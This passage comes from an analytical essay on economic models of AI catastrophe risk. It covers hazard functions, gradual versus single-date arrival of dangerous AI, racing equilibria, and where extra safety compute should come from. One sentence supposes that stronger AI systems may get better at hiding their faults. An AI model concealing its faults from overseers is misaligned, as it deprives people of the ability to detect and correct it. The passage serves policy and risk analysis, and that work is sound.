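Lichtenberg could estimate how the hazard of completing a research project changed over time because contractors had reported on many projects. No AI catastrophe has happened, so no similar record exists. Ten years without one would be strong evidence only against a constant hazard above about 30 percent a year. It would be even weaker evidence about future systems, which may be far more capable than those of the past decade.

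Navaie compares AI with commercial aviation, where engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They have long records of failures, know the main ways aircraft fail and can expect these to stay broadly the same. Alignment researchers have none of these advantages, so Navaie uses the aviation target to illustrate a high standard of evidence rather than proposing it as a target for AI.

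Hazard functions for AI catastrophe therefore rest on judgement. Gan tries both the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of catastrophe and a 25 percent chance. The best rule he finds that takes extra safety compute only from customers lowers the chance from 75 to 51 percent in the first case and from 25 to 14 percent in the second. He acknowledges that matching the AI Futures Project's figures doesn't show that his hazard functions are right.

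Smaller accidents can provide some data, but researchers would still need to know how the hazard of a minor accident relates to that of a catastrophe. Without knowing that, they can use a model to derive the implications of an estimate of the danger, but not to confirm the estimate.

### Does AI arrive on a single date?

The deadline models assume that dangerous AI arrives on a single date, much as a patent race ends on the day somebody succeeds. But AI may become dangerous gradually, or in some ways years before others.

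Suppose AI brings a cumulative hazard of 1, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, and a safeguard halves the hazard from the day it is ready. If the entire hazard falls on one day at the end of year 10, finishing the safeguard a year before that day cuts the chance to 39 percent, while finishing it a year after leaves the chance at 63 percent. If the same hazard is spread evenly from the end of year 5 to the end of year 15, the chance is 50 percent with the earlier safeguard and 55 percent with the later one.

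Gradual arrival makes a late safeguard more useful, so a funder loses less by keeping some money back. But the danger may also begin before the date people are planning for. In the example, a safeguard has to be ready by the end of year 5 to have its full effect.

Early, limited accidents could also help researchers learn what goes wrong and encourage governments to act. Such accidents are much less useful if stronger systems fail in new ways or get better at hiding their faults.

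Some later models do not use a single arrival date. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger can begin, stop and begin again as capability and safety advance. In Gan's model, the danger varies with the level of capability.

Gan's baseline still has a final date because he assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. In one alternative, the danger continues after the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 99 percent even under a rule that moves extra compute into safety research. In that case, a plan that covers only the takeoff is far too short.

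### Can a model be useful without measurements?

Defenders of these models can answer that many decisions don't require a precise probability of catastrophe. It may be enough to know which way a change pushes the result, or when the best choice changes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, faster safety progress or greater patience makes firms more willing to pace, and we can learn this without measuring the hazard.

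Such results still depend on the shape of the hazard function, which nobody has measured either. In the earlier example with a constant hazard above the safety threshold, fast enough safety progress rules out racing as an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard instead rises linearly with the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capability. This is because rapid safety progress keeps the gap small, which limits the danger of racing.

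Gan's comparison of two sources of compute for safety gives the defenders better support. A regulator can take the extra compute from customers or from capability research. With his baseline inputs, taking it from customers is better if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff, because slower research would delay a large benefit to them. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. This threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75, 25 or 5 percent, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on where the compute should come from.

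They would also have to agree on how much customers value extra AI services. If the value rises in direct proportion to the amount of service, the threshold falls to 36.5 percent. If each further unit adds much less value than the one before, the threshold can exceed 100 percent, and capability research should then give up compute no matter how much customers could use. Economists can estimate the value of these services, unlike the hazard of catastrophe, from what customers already buy.
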